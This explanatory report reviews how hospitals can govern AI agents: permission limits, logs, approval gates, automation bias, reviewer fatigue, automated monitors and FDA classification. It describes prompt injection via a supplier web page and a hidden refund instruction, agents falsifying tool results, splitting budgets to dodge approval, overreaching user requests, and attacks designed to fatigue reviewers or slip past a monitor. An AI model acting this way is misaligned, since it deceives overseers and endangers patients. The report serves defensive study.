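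Gates on single actions can still miss harm that builds up over many actions. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a hypothetical purchasing agent that may spend up to 50,000 rupees per order. A supplier's web page contains a planted instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable, and the agent places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. The limit per order does not prevent this, but a cap on the number of orders or the total spent would stop it sooner. A booking agent could have a similar cap on appointments per hour.

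For reversible actions, Darapaneni and colleagues want each tool to have a named action that undoes its effects, so that software can, for example, cancel a booking without waiting for someone to raise a ticket. They note that an action counts as reversible only if its effects in the world can be undone, not just the change to the database, because people may already have read an email by the time the sender recalls it.

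When these measures fail, a log shows what happened. Roberts and Kowalczyk (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare*, argue that nobody can keep up with an agent as it works, so supervisors have to rely on the log. Most health-record software already logs who opened which record and when. For an agent, the log must also show the order of the steps, the source of each instruction, the permission behind each action and the person who approved it. The software around the model should write this log, rather than the agent, because the agents in the Hugging Face incident sometimes falsified tool results.

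### Three decisions for the arteritis patient

The agent may read the patient's ESR without asking, because reading changes nothing in the record and a doctor will see the result before deciding on treatment. The permission should cover only this patient, to protect other patients' privacy. Ordinary software should also reject any ESR from before the current illness, which would catch the four-month-old value even if the model overlooked it.

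The agent may also book the scan, within limits. *Norwegian society of rheumatology recommendations on diagnosis and treatment* calls for referral to a fast-track clinic or a rheumatologist within 24 hours, so the danger is booking too late. The agent can take any free urgent slot in that period, and staff can cancel it if the patient doesn't need the scan. A later slot needs a person's approval. The agent may not move another patient's appointment to make room, because it has no information about how urgent that patient's scan is.

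Starting steroids needs a doctor's approval every time, because nobody can take back a dose and the decision can be difficult. The agent can prepare the order and list reasons for caution, but it has no permission to place it. *P055 Preventable sight loss in giant cell arteritis* (Sheik-Ali and Suresh, 2026) describes an 86-year-old woman who had permanently lost the sight of one eye by the time doctors diagnosed her arteritis. She also had osteoporosis and a previous femur fracture, which complicated the choice of treatment to protect her bones from the steroids.

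Her case also shows why approval must be fast. In *Giant cell arteritis*, Bilton and Mollan (2023) describe immediate high-dose steroids as the standard emergency treatment and report that one patient in five still loses vision. Under the Norwegian recommendations, tests should not delay treatment. An approval gate that holds the order until someone checks an inbox on Monday could therefore do more harm than the mistakes it prevents.

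*Fast-track pathway for giant cell arteritis* describes a service whose rules a hospital could adapt. Patients whose sight was affected received urgent intravenous steroids and had scans at any hour, while the others had a consultation within 24 to 72 hours. If a letter mentions any loss of vision, the agent could alert the on-call doctor at once, without waiting for the ESR or the scan. If nobody answers within ten minutes, it could try a second doctor, but it should never treat the lack of a reply as approval.

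### Checking a whole run

Once a system runs the whole referral service, it can do harm through steps that are each permitted. Moving a patient one place down the list is trivial, but a week of such moves could leave that patient unseen. Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of two purchasing agents that split a budget so that neither spends enough to need a person's approval. Monitoring therefore has to cover the agents' combined actions and what happens to patients. For arteritis referrals, it could track how long each patient has waited and raise an alarm if anyone with visual symptoms has no appointment.

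Delegation needs a separate control. Darapaneni and colleagues require software to check at every handover that an agent passes on no more authority than it holds, and to check again when an agent acts. Suppose each handover has an 8% chance of a request for too much authority. With no checks, about 49% (1 − 0.92⁸) of tasks with eight handovers would end in an action outside the original authority. If the handover checks refuse 95% of excess requests, this falls to about 3%. A final check that stops 90% of the remainder lowers it to about 0.3%.

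These rates are illustrative. The formula also assumes that handovers fail independently, which would not be true if an attacker controlled the first document. In the same model, 34% of tasks drift from their purpose without any agent exceeding its authority, and no permission check affects that figure. The scheduling agent that sorted arteritis patients by ESR made this kind of mistake, so only monitoring the results could have exposed it.

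A system's alarms should go to a named owner who understands the system and has the power to change its limits. A manager who is named on a form but has neither the understanding nor the power offers little protection. Roberts and Kowalczyk describe an agent that sends a request nobody has reviewed, which an insurer refuses a week later. They ask who is responsible for handling the refusal and whether the care team hears of it in time to act.

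Handover rules determine when the system must pass a case to a person. *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents* (Bisson, Voelker and colleagues, 2026) proposes clinical thresholds, such as a high-risk or irreversible step, that trigger human intervention, with a record of who intervened. The referral service also needs a rule for goals it cannot meet. When urgent patients outnumber the slots, it should report the shortage to its owner rather than change the urgency codes.

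The system also needs a reliable way to stop. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* asks hospitals to specify which conditions pause the system automatically, who may pause and restart it, how staff do the work in the meantime, and how often they test all this. It recommends rehearsals because they can expose problems that don't show up in a diagram, such as a pause that doesn't reach every component or a manual fallback that depends on someone who doesn't work at night. Stopping also leaves work half done. Darapaneni and colleagues want the software to save the state of the run when it stops, which would let staff see which patients still have no appointment.

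Incident reports should cover unexpected actions by agents as well as injuries. The guide counts an action that surprises clinicians as a safety event, even if the action was correct, because the surprise shows that they did not understand what they were supervising. Reporting these events could alert a hospital to a problem before it harms anyone.

### Where the published proposals differ

Darapaneni and colleagues match safeguards to categories in the most detail. They divide systems into six levels by what each can do without a person involved when it acts.

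| Level | New power at this level | What most needs governing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt and response | Using data and drawing inferences | The output |
| 2. Retrieval | None | The retrieval |
| 3. Tool use | Using tools | The tool call |
| 4. Single agent | Taking actions | The action and its budget |
| 5. Several agents | Delegating | The handover |
| 6. Swarm | None | The whole fleet |

Oversight can take three forms, depending on how much autonomy a system has. At the lowest level of autonomy, a person makes the decisions. At intermediate levels, a person approves certain classes of action. At the highest level, a person monitors the fleet of agents and can shut it down. An organisation should choose the level for each class of task instead of accepting the software's default.

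The levels roughly follow the division into LLMs, agents and agentic systems, with one important mismatch. Level 5 begins when agents delegate, so a single agent told to run the whole referral service would be at level 4. A hospital that followed the table literally would check that agent's actions and budget but might not monitor the run as a whole.

Roberts and Kowalczyk, who both work for health software companies, instead want hospitals to govern the pathway an agent takes. They would judge an agent by whether it completed the right workflow, used only permitted actions, followed the organisation's policy and passed cases to people when it should. They look at the pathway as well as the outcome because an agent can reach a correct result in a risky way. Their article lists what to govern but doesn't give rules for particular actions.

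Kantor places permissions, logs and memory in the "harness", the software around the model, so a hospital could tighten them without changing the model. Kantor leaves open whether even experienced people can govern long automated workflows, and calls for something better than "a checkbox nod to a human-in-the-loop". Bisson and colleagues put more trust in human oversight, and want a practitioner, the patient or the patient's representative to be able to question and reject any decision an agent makes.

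An agent could act within its permissions and still override what a patient wants, a problem Bisson and colleagues also address. In their fictional case, a 67-year-old with metastatic pancreatic cancer wants aggressive treatment, but an agent recommends palliative care because further treatment would probably bring little benefit and serious side effects. They propose a profile of each patient's wishes and a separate "ethical reasoning module" that reviews the agent's decisions and records the trade-offs. However, if that module runs on a similar model, it may miss the same problems the agent misses.

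Li and colleagues propose a framework for institutions that covers seven areas, including monitoring, human oversight, fairness audits and ethics review. They also propose that better-resourced hospitals pilot high-risk agents first. The framework is broader than the other proposals but offers less guidance on individual tool calls.

For the steroid order, these approaches mostly lead to the same safeguard, human involvement. Darapaneni and colleagues would send the order to a person because it is irreversible, and Bisson and colleagues would have it trigger human intervention. Li and colleagues cite a 2022 Chinese rule that prohibits automatically generated prescriptions and requires an identifiable physician. The harder disagreements concern administrative actions, such as prior authorizations, where mistakes cause harm more slowly.

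### Which measures researchers have tested

Most of these measures are recommendations. Li and colleagues describe their framework as a proposal that still needs testing in hospitals, and only 4 of their 58 sources dealt substantively with human oversight. Bisson and colleagues, Kantor, Roberts and Kowalczyk, and *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* report no trials of the safeguards they recommend. Darapaneni and colleagues' permission rules passed all 12 test cases, and their simulation matched their delegation formula. These results suggest that the code and the arithmetic work as intended, but they can't show how often a real agent would exceed its authority.

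The evidence is better for safeguards on outputs and tools. Work on OpenManus showed that a filter can catch many invented details, and work on clinical calculators showed that validated tools can prevent many wrong answers. The Penda Health trial supports giving an LLM's advice to a clinician who makes every decision, but it did not test an approval gate on an agent.

Evidence on monitoring and recovery is less encouraging. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, no alarm led to a full repair, and returning the agent to an earlier state would often not have been enough. These were not clinical systems, but the findings are a reason for hospitals to test what happens after an alarm as well as whether it goes off.

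Least privilege has the strongest case among the untested measures. Computer scientists named the principle in 1975. It removes a system's power to do something, so it does not depend on a model or a tired reviewer to detect a problem. Approval gates, handover rules and named owners depend on people responding well, so it is riskier to assume they work.

### Whether approval gates remove the benefit

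Agents save time largely because nobody has to attend to each step. If staff at MUSC Health had to review every prior authorization, much of the time saved could disappear. Darapaneni and colleagues give a simple model of this trade-off, in which the expected cost per action is

c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa).

Here a is the share of actions that run without review, c is the cost of reviewing one action, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β is how much errors spread as more actions go unreviewed. If h is greater than c, the total cost is lowest when every action is reviewed. If h is smaller, the total cost is lowest at a = (c − h)/(2βh), or at full autonomy if that formula gives more than 1.

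With β at 1.5 and harm at 0.3 times the cost of review, the best policy lets 78% of actions run without review. Reviewing everything would cost about 37% more than this policy, and reviewing nothing about 3% more, so the objection to heavy gating is right for low-risk actions. But if harm rises to 0.8 times the cost of review, the best policy lets only 8% of actions run without review. The model shows why a single rule for every action would be wasteful, dangerous or both, but it can't be used to set a hospital's thresholds because, as Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has estimated these quantities.

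A gate on the steroid decision keeps most of the agent's benefit for the arteritis patient. A doctor already had to make that decision before the hospital had an agent, so the gate adds no new one, and the agent still saves the time spent searching the record and finding a slot. A gate on reading the ESR would add work and prevent very little harm. Roberts and Kowalczyk expect most of the near-term value of agents to come from narrow, repetitive work such as referral intake, where many actions are reversible and need few gates.

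The model leaves out the harm from waiting for approval. *Recommendations for defining giant cell arteritis fast-track clinics* reports that permanent blindness fell from 19–37% of new cases to 2–13% after such clinics opened. The clinics also brought in specialist skills, so speed may not explain the whole improvement. Still, a slow approval gate could reverse some of it. A hospital that cannot staff a fast gate at night should send patients with visual symptoms straight to emergency care, as it would without an agent.

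Permissions can also be too tight. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a government complaints system that receives a hidden instruction to issue a 5,000-rupee refund. Their delegation check blocks the refund because the agent requesting it isn't authorized to order payments. But the system is supposed to issue refunds of up to that amount, and the same check would block a legitimate refund requested in the same way.

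For some tasks, requiring approval will remove most of the benefit of using an agent. If the work is almost entirely changing medication lists and placing orders, a doctor will have to approve nearly every step, and the agent will mostly write drafts, which a plain LLM can do at lower cost. A hospital would probably do better to use a plain LLM for such a task and have a doctor place the orders.

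## How well human review catches errors

Requiring a doctor to approve a steroid order protects the patient only if the doctor notices when the order is wrong. In experiments, some reviewers have rejected most of a machine's mistakes, while others have approved nearly all of them.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output that one's own check would have shown to be wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, researchers first described it in aviation and later documented it among clinicians using software that advises them. The review considers it plausible that language models make the problem worse, because fluent text can convey more confidence than the answer deserves, but found no study that tested this directly. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 analysis by Parasuraman and Manzey that attributes over-reliance to how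 people divide limited attention.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which dealt mainly with industrial plants. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. People struggle to watch for rare faults for longer than about half an hour. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice, and operators need them most in the unusual situations the machine can't handle. Kantor applies this to agents and suggests that medicine may now be at "peak oversight". Today's clinicians trained before AI was widespread, but their successors may have to supervise work they never learned to do.

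### Physicians shown wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell less, from 82% to 46%. A product that was wrong this often would probably not stay in use, so the figures don't predict error rates in a clinic.

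Training does not remove the effect either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate an LLM's output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians were offered the recommendations unchanged, while the other half were offered a version with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians offered sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

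Those scores cover all six cases. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. Both groups had an LLM, so the trial does not show how well the physicians would have done alone. Part of the gap may have arisen because physicians lost good advice rather than because they accepted bad advice.

Warnings seem to help reviewers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with access to ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's usual accuracy on tests and, for each recommendation, a rating and a traffic light that combined the judgements of three other LLMs. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). However,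 the traffic light could still be green for an error that all three of the other models miss.

Explanations of an AI's advice have not reliably helped people catch its errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not solve the problem. In another study it cites, explanations that contained errors still made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis.

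Pathologists who examined the slides themselves were harder to mislead. In the trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and 12 readings met the strict definition of harm from adopting its error. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in an image before they saw the AI's estimate. The AI's advice led them to correct a wrong judgement about a 25% threshold in 29 of 560 assessments and to abandon a correct one in 38 (about 7%). Time pressure did not make them abandon correct judgements more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

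Doctors may also be more independent in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, compared notes written by doctors with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which suggests that the doctors with the chatbot were not simply copying its assessments. The comparison does not show whether they would have caught a mistake in those assessments.

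A doctor who approves an agent's steroid order may see only the agent's summary, which makes the task more like reviewing the written cases than the pathology slides. The hospital could ask the doctor to read the referral letter and record a view before seeing the agent's recommendation. This would take longer, but it would give the doctor an independent judgement to compare with the agent's.

### Approval without reading

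Approving an agent's actions is more repetitive than judging a diagnosis. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. That rate alone does not prove carelessness, because most requests are probably safe. Anthropic therefore commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work. Partway through each session, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. About 17% blocked it when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% did after 50 or more requests.

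Anthropic used these results to argue for its own automated check, and the testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at risk. A doctor responsible for a real patient has more reason to look carefully. But the decline over a session matters for any system that asks the same person for approval many times a day. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented before starting work, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. This difference suggests that people engage more with one substantial decision than with many small ones, though they may just have had more preferences about plans.

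People also approve too much for reasons other than tiredness. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a scripted day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action approved 40.3% of these overreaching actions, even though their 18 decisions took less than two and a half minutes in total. Many of the overreaching actions looked helpful. For example, 30 of the 34 participants in this group let the assistant call the airport, unasked, to confirm a flight, and some may have welcomed the call.

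Another group could set standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. Their rate of blocking excessive actions was about 20 percentage points lower. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions the assistant asked about. Participants in every group reported a high sense of control, so a hospital cannot judge how well its approval gates work by asking staff whether they feel in control.

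The wording of an approval request also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. An approval request in a hospital should therefore read "start prednisolone 60 mg today", not "update order 4471".

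Suppliers could misread a long record of approvals as permission to remove a human approval step. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Attackers could exploit the same weakness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

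### Loss of skill

Reviewers may also become worse at the work they are supposed to check. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it.

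The study covered four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detecting software in late 2021. Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that the study compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI before the software was introduced with 648 done without AI afterwards. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier procedures and 22.4% of the later ones. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop. After adjustment for factors such as the patient's age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

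The study was observational, so something else that changed between the two periods could explain part of the drop. The period after the change was also short. The doctors may have become less attentive without the software's prompts, rather than losing the ability to recognise an adenoma. Detection without AI has held steady elsewhere after similar software came into use, so the decline is not inevitable.

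Staff who handle arteritis referrals may stop looking for jaw pain and visual symptoms in the letters if an agent always picks them out. An approval gate would then depend on a skill they no longer practise. A hospital could have staff assess some letters without the agent each week and compare the results. This would maintain the skill and show whether it was declining.

### What it costs to review everything

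Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, of which 1% are wrong. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each action needs 8 hours and 20 minutes without a break. If the reviewer catches 70% of the errors, that is seven out of ten, or one for about every 71 minutes of review. If the reviewer caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, eight or nine errors would get through instead of three.

Darapaneni and colleagues balance harm against review cost with an equation that leaves out errors that reviewers miss. In the equation, a reviewed action costs c and never does harm, while an unreviewed action does expected harm h, which grows if errors spread (β).

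Suppose instead that reviewers catch a share q of errors. Reviewing an action then costs c and leaves (1 − q)h of the expected harm. If errors do not spread, review is worthwhile only when c + (1 − q)h is less than h, which means qh is greater than c.

In the example, h is 1% of the harm from an average error. With q at 0.7, a 30-second review is worthwhile only if the average error does at least as much harm as losing 71 minutes of the reviewer's time. With q at 0.136, the threshold rises to more than six hours. A wrong steroid dose could easily do more harm than that, but a misspelt name in a letter would not.

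When errors can spread, the cost is lowest if the share of actions left unreviewed is (c − qh)/(2βh), where q is the share of errors the reviewer catches, as long as the result lies between 0 and 1. This assumes that errors reviewers miss do not spread further. If β is 1.5 and h is 0.8 times c, a hospital with a perfect reviewer should leave 8% of actions unreviewed, and one whose reviewer catches 70% of errors should leave 18%. The hospital with the weaker reviewer does less review, but its lowest achievable cost is still about a fifth higher. Poor review of dangerous actions is therefore a reason to improve the review or withhold the power to act, not to stop requiring review.

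### When it pays to review fewer actions

Darapaneni and colleagues add two limits to the calculation. The law may require review of some actions regardless of cost, and an organisation has a limited number of reviewers.

Suppose 100 of the agent's 1,000 actions are risky steps, such as medication orders, and these contain four of the ten errors. The other 900 actions are easy to reverse, and each of their six errors takes ten minutes to fix. If the reviewer checks only the 100 risky actions, they can spend two minutes on each instead of 30 seconds. The table is based on the assumption that the extra time raises the share of errors caught in these actions to 90%.

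| Policy | Review time per day | Serious errors missed, out of 4 | Minor errors missed, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action, 30 seconds each | 8 hours 20 minutes | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| A random tenth, 30 seconds each | 50 minutes | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| Risky actions only, 2 minutes each | 3 hours 20 minutes | 0.4 | 6 |

Checking only risky actions misses fewer serious errors than checking every action, and takes less than half the time. Reviewing the 900 routine actions would take seven and a half hours and catch about four errors, which staff could have fixed afterwards in 42 minutes in total. The result depends on the software sorting the actions correctly. If it classed a change to a steroid dose as routine, nobody would check the change.

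Random sampling prevents few errors, but it can show how often they occur. Over 20 days, a sample of one in ten would cover 2,000 actions and about 20 errors. The reviewer would catch about 14 of these, enough to notice if a new version of the model made several times as many mistakes. Sampling therefore suits routine actions, where a hospital can tolerate individual errors but needs to detect a change in the error rate.

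*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Microsoft has argued for sending only high-impact or uncertain actions to reviewers. High impact is the safer criterion because a hospital can define it in advance. Uncertainty is harder to use if the software relies on the model to flag its own possible errors, since a model that misreads an old ESR as current may assign high confidence to that reading.

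All these calculations depend on q, which a hospital can measure by planting known errors among the requests in a test system. It should do this late in a shift as well as at the start.

### Near-total oversight in practice

*The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents in healthcare currently work under near-total human oversight, despite marketing that promises autonomy. The study drew on interviews with 20 developers, researchers, clinicians and others who work with healthcare AI in the United States. One participant called current systems "0% autonomous". Another described an assistant for programming brain stimulators that cut a clinician's time per patient from 15 minutes to five, although the clinician still checked the settings before they took effect.

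Aránguiz Dias and colleagues argue that safety, regulation and legal liability, as well as technical weaknesses, keep people in charge. They expect agents to remain assistants until the rules on accountability change. They advise developers to begin with low-stakes administrative work, keep a system's reasoning readable, and build limits into its design instead of relying on policy alone. They also want researchers to test systems with the human oversight those systems will have in use. A diagnostic score from a system working alone is weak evidence of how well a product that always needs a clinician's approval will perform.

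The interviews took place between August and December 2025, mostly with people from academic centres, technology companies or research institutions. The conclusion fits clinical decisions better than administration, since MUSC Health already completes many prior authorizations with no person involved. The study shows that people review the work but doesn't measure how many errors they catch. One participant thought verification was "probably a bigger bottleneck than generation". If so, better models could give reviewers more work to check.

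### Signing off after the consultation

A physician can keep the final decision without watching every step. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) tested g-AMIE, a Google system that interviews a patient by text, then drafts a clinical note and a message with a proposed diagnosis and plan. During the interview, a separate agent checks each reply and removes any individual medical advice. A physician later reviews the case and can edit the note, approve the message or arrange a follow-up consultation. The patient receives no diagnosis or plan before this review, so it is still an approval gate, but it covers a whole case instead of each reply.

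Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. In each scenario, g-AMIE, an early-career physician, and either a nurse practitioner or a physician assistant each interviewed the patient under the same ban on giving advice. The overseeing physicians did not know who had conducted each interview. They accepted g-AMIE's message in 93.3% of scenarios, sometimes after edits, and spent about 40% less time than physicians in an earlier study spent on full text consultations. g-AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the early-career physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

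Independent physicians judged that the overseers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only about four of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. The overseers consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had invented, but they found the long notes demanding to review and wanted more flexible ways to contact the patient or escalate care. Vedadi and colleagues caution that the overseers and raters may have had different ideas of what a good note should contain. The clinicians in the comparison groups were also working in an unfamiliar way, so the study probably underestimates their performance.

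*AI Consilium* describes randomised trials by Goh, Everett and their colleagues in which physicians working with a model did not clearly outperform the model alone. The trials used test cases and did not measure everything a physician can contribute, such as an examination or knowledge of the patient. Still, they are a reason not to assume that a physician's sign-off improves a good diagnosis.

Aránguiz Dias and colleagues show why a physician remains responsible, and g-AMIE shows that this does not require constant supervision. The telehealth company Alan supervises its chatbot Mo more closely, requiring a general practitioner to rate every reply within 15 minutes. This catches bad replies sooner, but the service can handle only as many conversations as the available doctors can review. Delayed sign-off avoids this limit and is reasonable as long as nothing irreversible happens in the meantime.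 It would suit an interview before a routine rheumatology appointment, but not a patient with suspected arteritis and blurred vision, who cannot wait until a doctor has time to read the note.

### Automated monitors

In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers saw (89%), and its performance did not decline as sessions went on. The testers blocked only six of the commands that the check allowed, so using both would have blocked 943. When the outside firm Apollo Research attacked the check with actions designed to get past it, the check missed 7% even after improvements. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

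A monitor that refers doubtful actions to a person still depends on that person's decision. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model reviewed the assistant's actions first and sent all seven excessive ones to the participants, who approved 46% of them. It is safer for the monitor to block the most dangerous actions outright, so that going ahead takes more than one click.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. The results from coding also may not carry over to medicine, because a monitor that recognises a command to delete a database may not recognise the wrong steroid dose for a particular patient.

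## How medical device regulators sort these systems

Hospitals choose how closely to supervise their software, but suppliers usually have to satisfy a medical device regulator before they can sell software for diagnosing or treating patients. The US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), published a discussion paper on 18 August 2026 titled *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It covers software that meets the legal definition of a medical device and produces its output with a generative model such as an LLM. The paper changes no rules and is not guidance, even in draft form. The FDA asked for comments by 19 October and left open whether existing law would allow the approaches the paper describes.

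### When software becomes a medical device

US law treats AI as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank. The FDA does not usually regulate software for administrative tasks such as scheduling or billing. Because classification depends on intended use, the same model can be part of a device in one product and not in another. ChatGPT will discuss a user's new headache, but the trade publication MedTech Dive notes that commercial chatbots currently fall outside the FDA's purview. A company that built the same model into a product for diagnosing arteritis would be selling a medical device.

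Congress has also exempted some software that advises clinicians. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA considers whether such software supports a clinician's judgement or replaces it, and whether the clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation. Software that links each claim in a draft assessment to the laboratory report therefore has a better case for exemption than software that gives only a conclusion.

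A single product can have both administrative and clinical functions. An arteritis agent that looks for a free ultrasound slot is scheduling. If it also uses the ESR and symptoms to decide which patients are urgent, it is making a clinical judgement, and its maker would find it hard to classify that as administration.

The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Most AI devices have reached the market through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the comparison covers intended use, technology and test performance. A device with no suitable predecessor can take a route called De Novo.

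### Why open-ended software is hard to review

A program that checks chest X-rays for a collapsed lung takes one kind of image and gives one of a few answers, so its maker can test it on a representative set of images. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes the FDA as saying that such testing may be impractical for generative devices because they have too many possible inputs and outputs. For example, two doctors may describe the same arteritis patient in different words, and one may also ask about a drug interaction that the maker never considered.

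The device may also change after the review. Its maker can alter the instructions, the document search or the filters, and the supplier of the underlying model can replace that model. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that US quality rules require a maker to verify a released device again when its design changes, but a generative device's performance may drift without any distinct change.

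The 510(k) comparison also becomes harder. A maker can compare two X-ray programs that detect the same condition, but it is much less clear which earlier device would count as equivalent to software that can answer almost any question about a patient.

### What has reached patients so far

In September 2026, a spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but no generative-AI devices. That still appears true in early December, though one product makes the statement hard to interpret.

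The product comes from UpDoc, which uses AI to follow up with patients between visits. The FDA cleared it through the 510(k) route on 23 December 2025, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, describes the product as an LLM-enabled function that clinicians supervise. The LLM conducts the conversation, while a fixed protocol determines the result. IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM Medical Device* repeats a description of the clearance as a "cage built around" the model. The two statements can both be true if the agency reserves the term "generative" for devices in which the model makes the medical decision. A buyer should not take the FDA's statement to mean that no cleared device contains an LLM, or UpDoc's clearance to mean that the FDA has accepted an LLM's clinical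 judgement.

Patients can also receive treatment from a generative device that the FDA has not authorised. The FDA's TEMPO pilot (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes) exempts participating companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, makes Unpacked, which provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. Innolitics reports that Unpacked is already on the US market and that its data will support a later 510(k) or De Novo application.

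Other companies stay outside the rules altogether. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer, told MedTech Dive that most generative tools now on sale are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by handling only administrative work.

### The two-axis grid

The FDA's proposed grid assesses each function of a product separately. The horizontal axis has four grades for what the function does. It can give non-directive information, such as a heart disease risk score, give action-directing information, such as telling a patient with chest pain to go to an emergency department, act under a clinician's supervision, or act with full autonomy. The vertical axis grades the harm that could result from relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

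Both axes affect how a system ranks. Innolitics reports that the agency puts advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy low on the grid and advice on adjusting a dose of long-acting insulin high, although both only give information. Among systems that act on their own, one that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Lenz compares the grid to the international standard for device risk management, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The horizontal axis roughly stands for probability, because a wrong output is more likely to reach the patient when there is less supervision.

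Several details could move a function on the grid:

- **Wording.** The agency treats directiveness as a matter of degree and looks at substance. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make an instruction less directive.
- **The user.** Patients may be less able than clinicians to recognise a wrong answer, and a generalist less able than a specialist.
- **Checkability.** Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* notes that the agency may place a function higher on the consequence axis if users cannot verify its output, even when it directs nobody to do anything.
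- **Length of the conversation.** A chat can begin with general information and end with instructions, so the agency would assess realistic whole conversations.
- **Errors in both directions.** Sending everyone to an emergency department also counts as harm.

The FDA's horizontal axis has more grades for advice than the OECD's four levels of autonomy, but fewer for action. Its grade for supervised action seems to include both devices that need a doctor to approve every order and devices that act while a doctor watches and can step in. Doctors catch errors at different points in these two arrangements, so two devices in the same place on the grid could give patients quite different protection.

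### Four products on the grid

The positions below are estimates from public descriptions of the products, not FDA decisions.

| Product | What it does | Activity | Consequence of a wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dexcom's glucose-sensor feature | Gives wellness tips based on the user's sensor data | Mostly non-directive | Limited |
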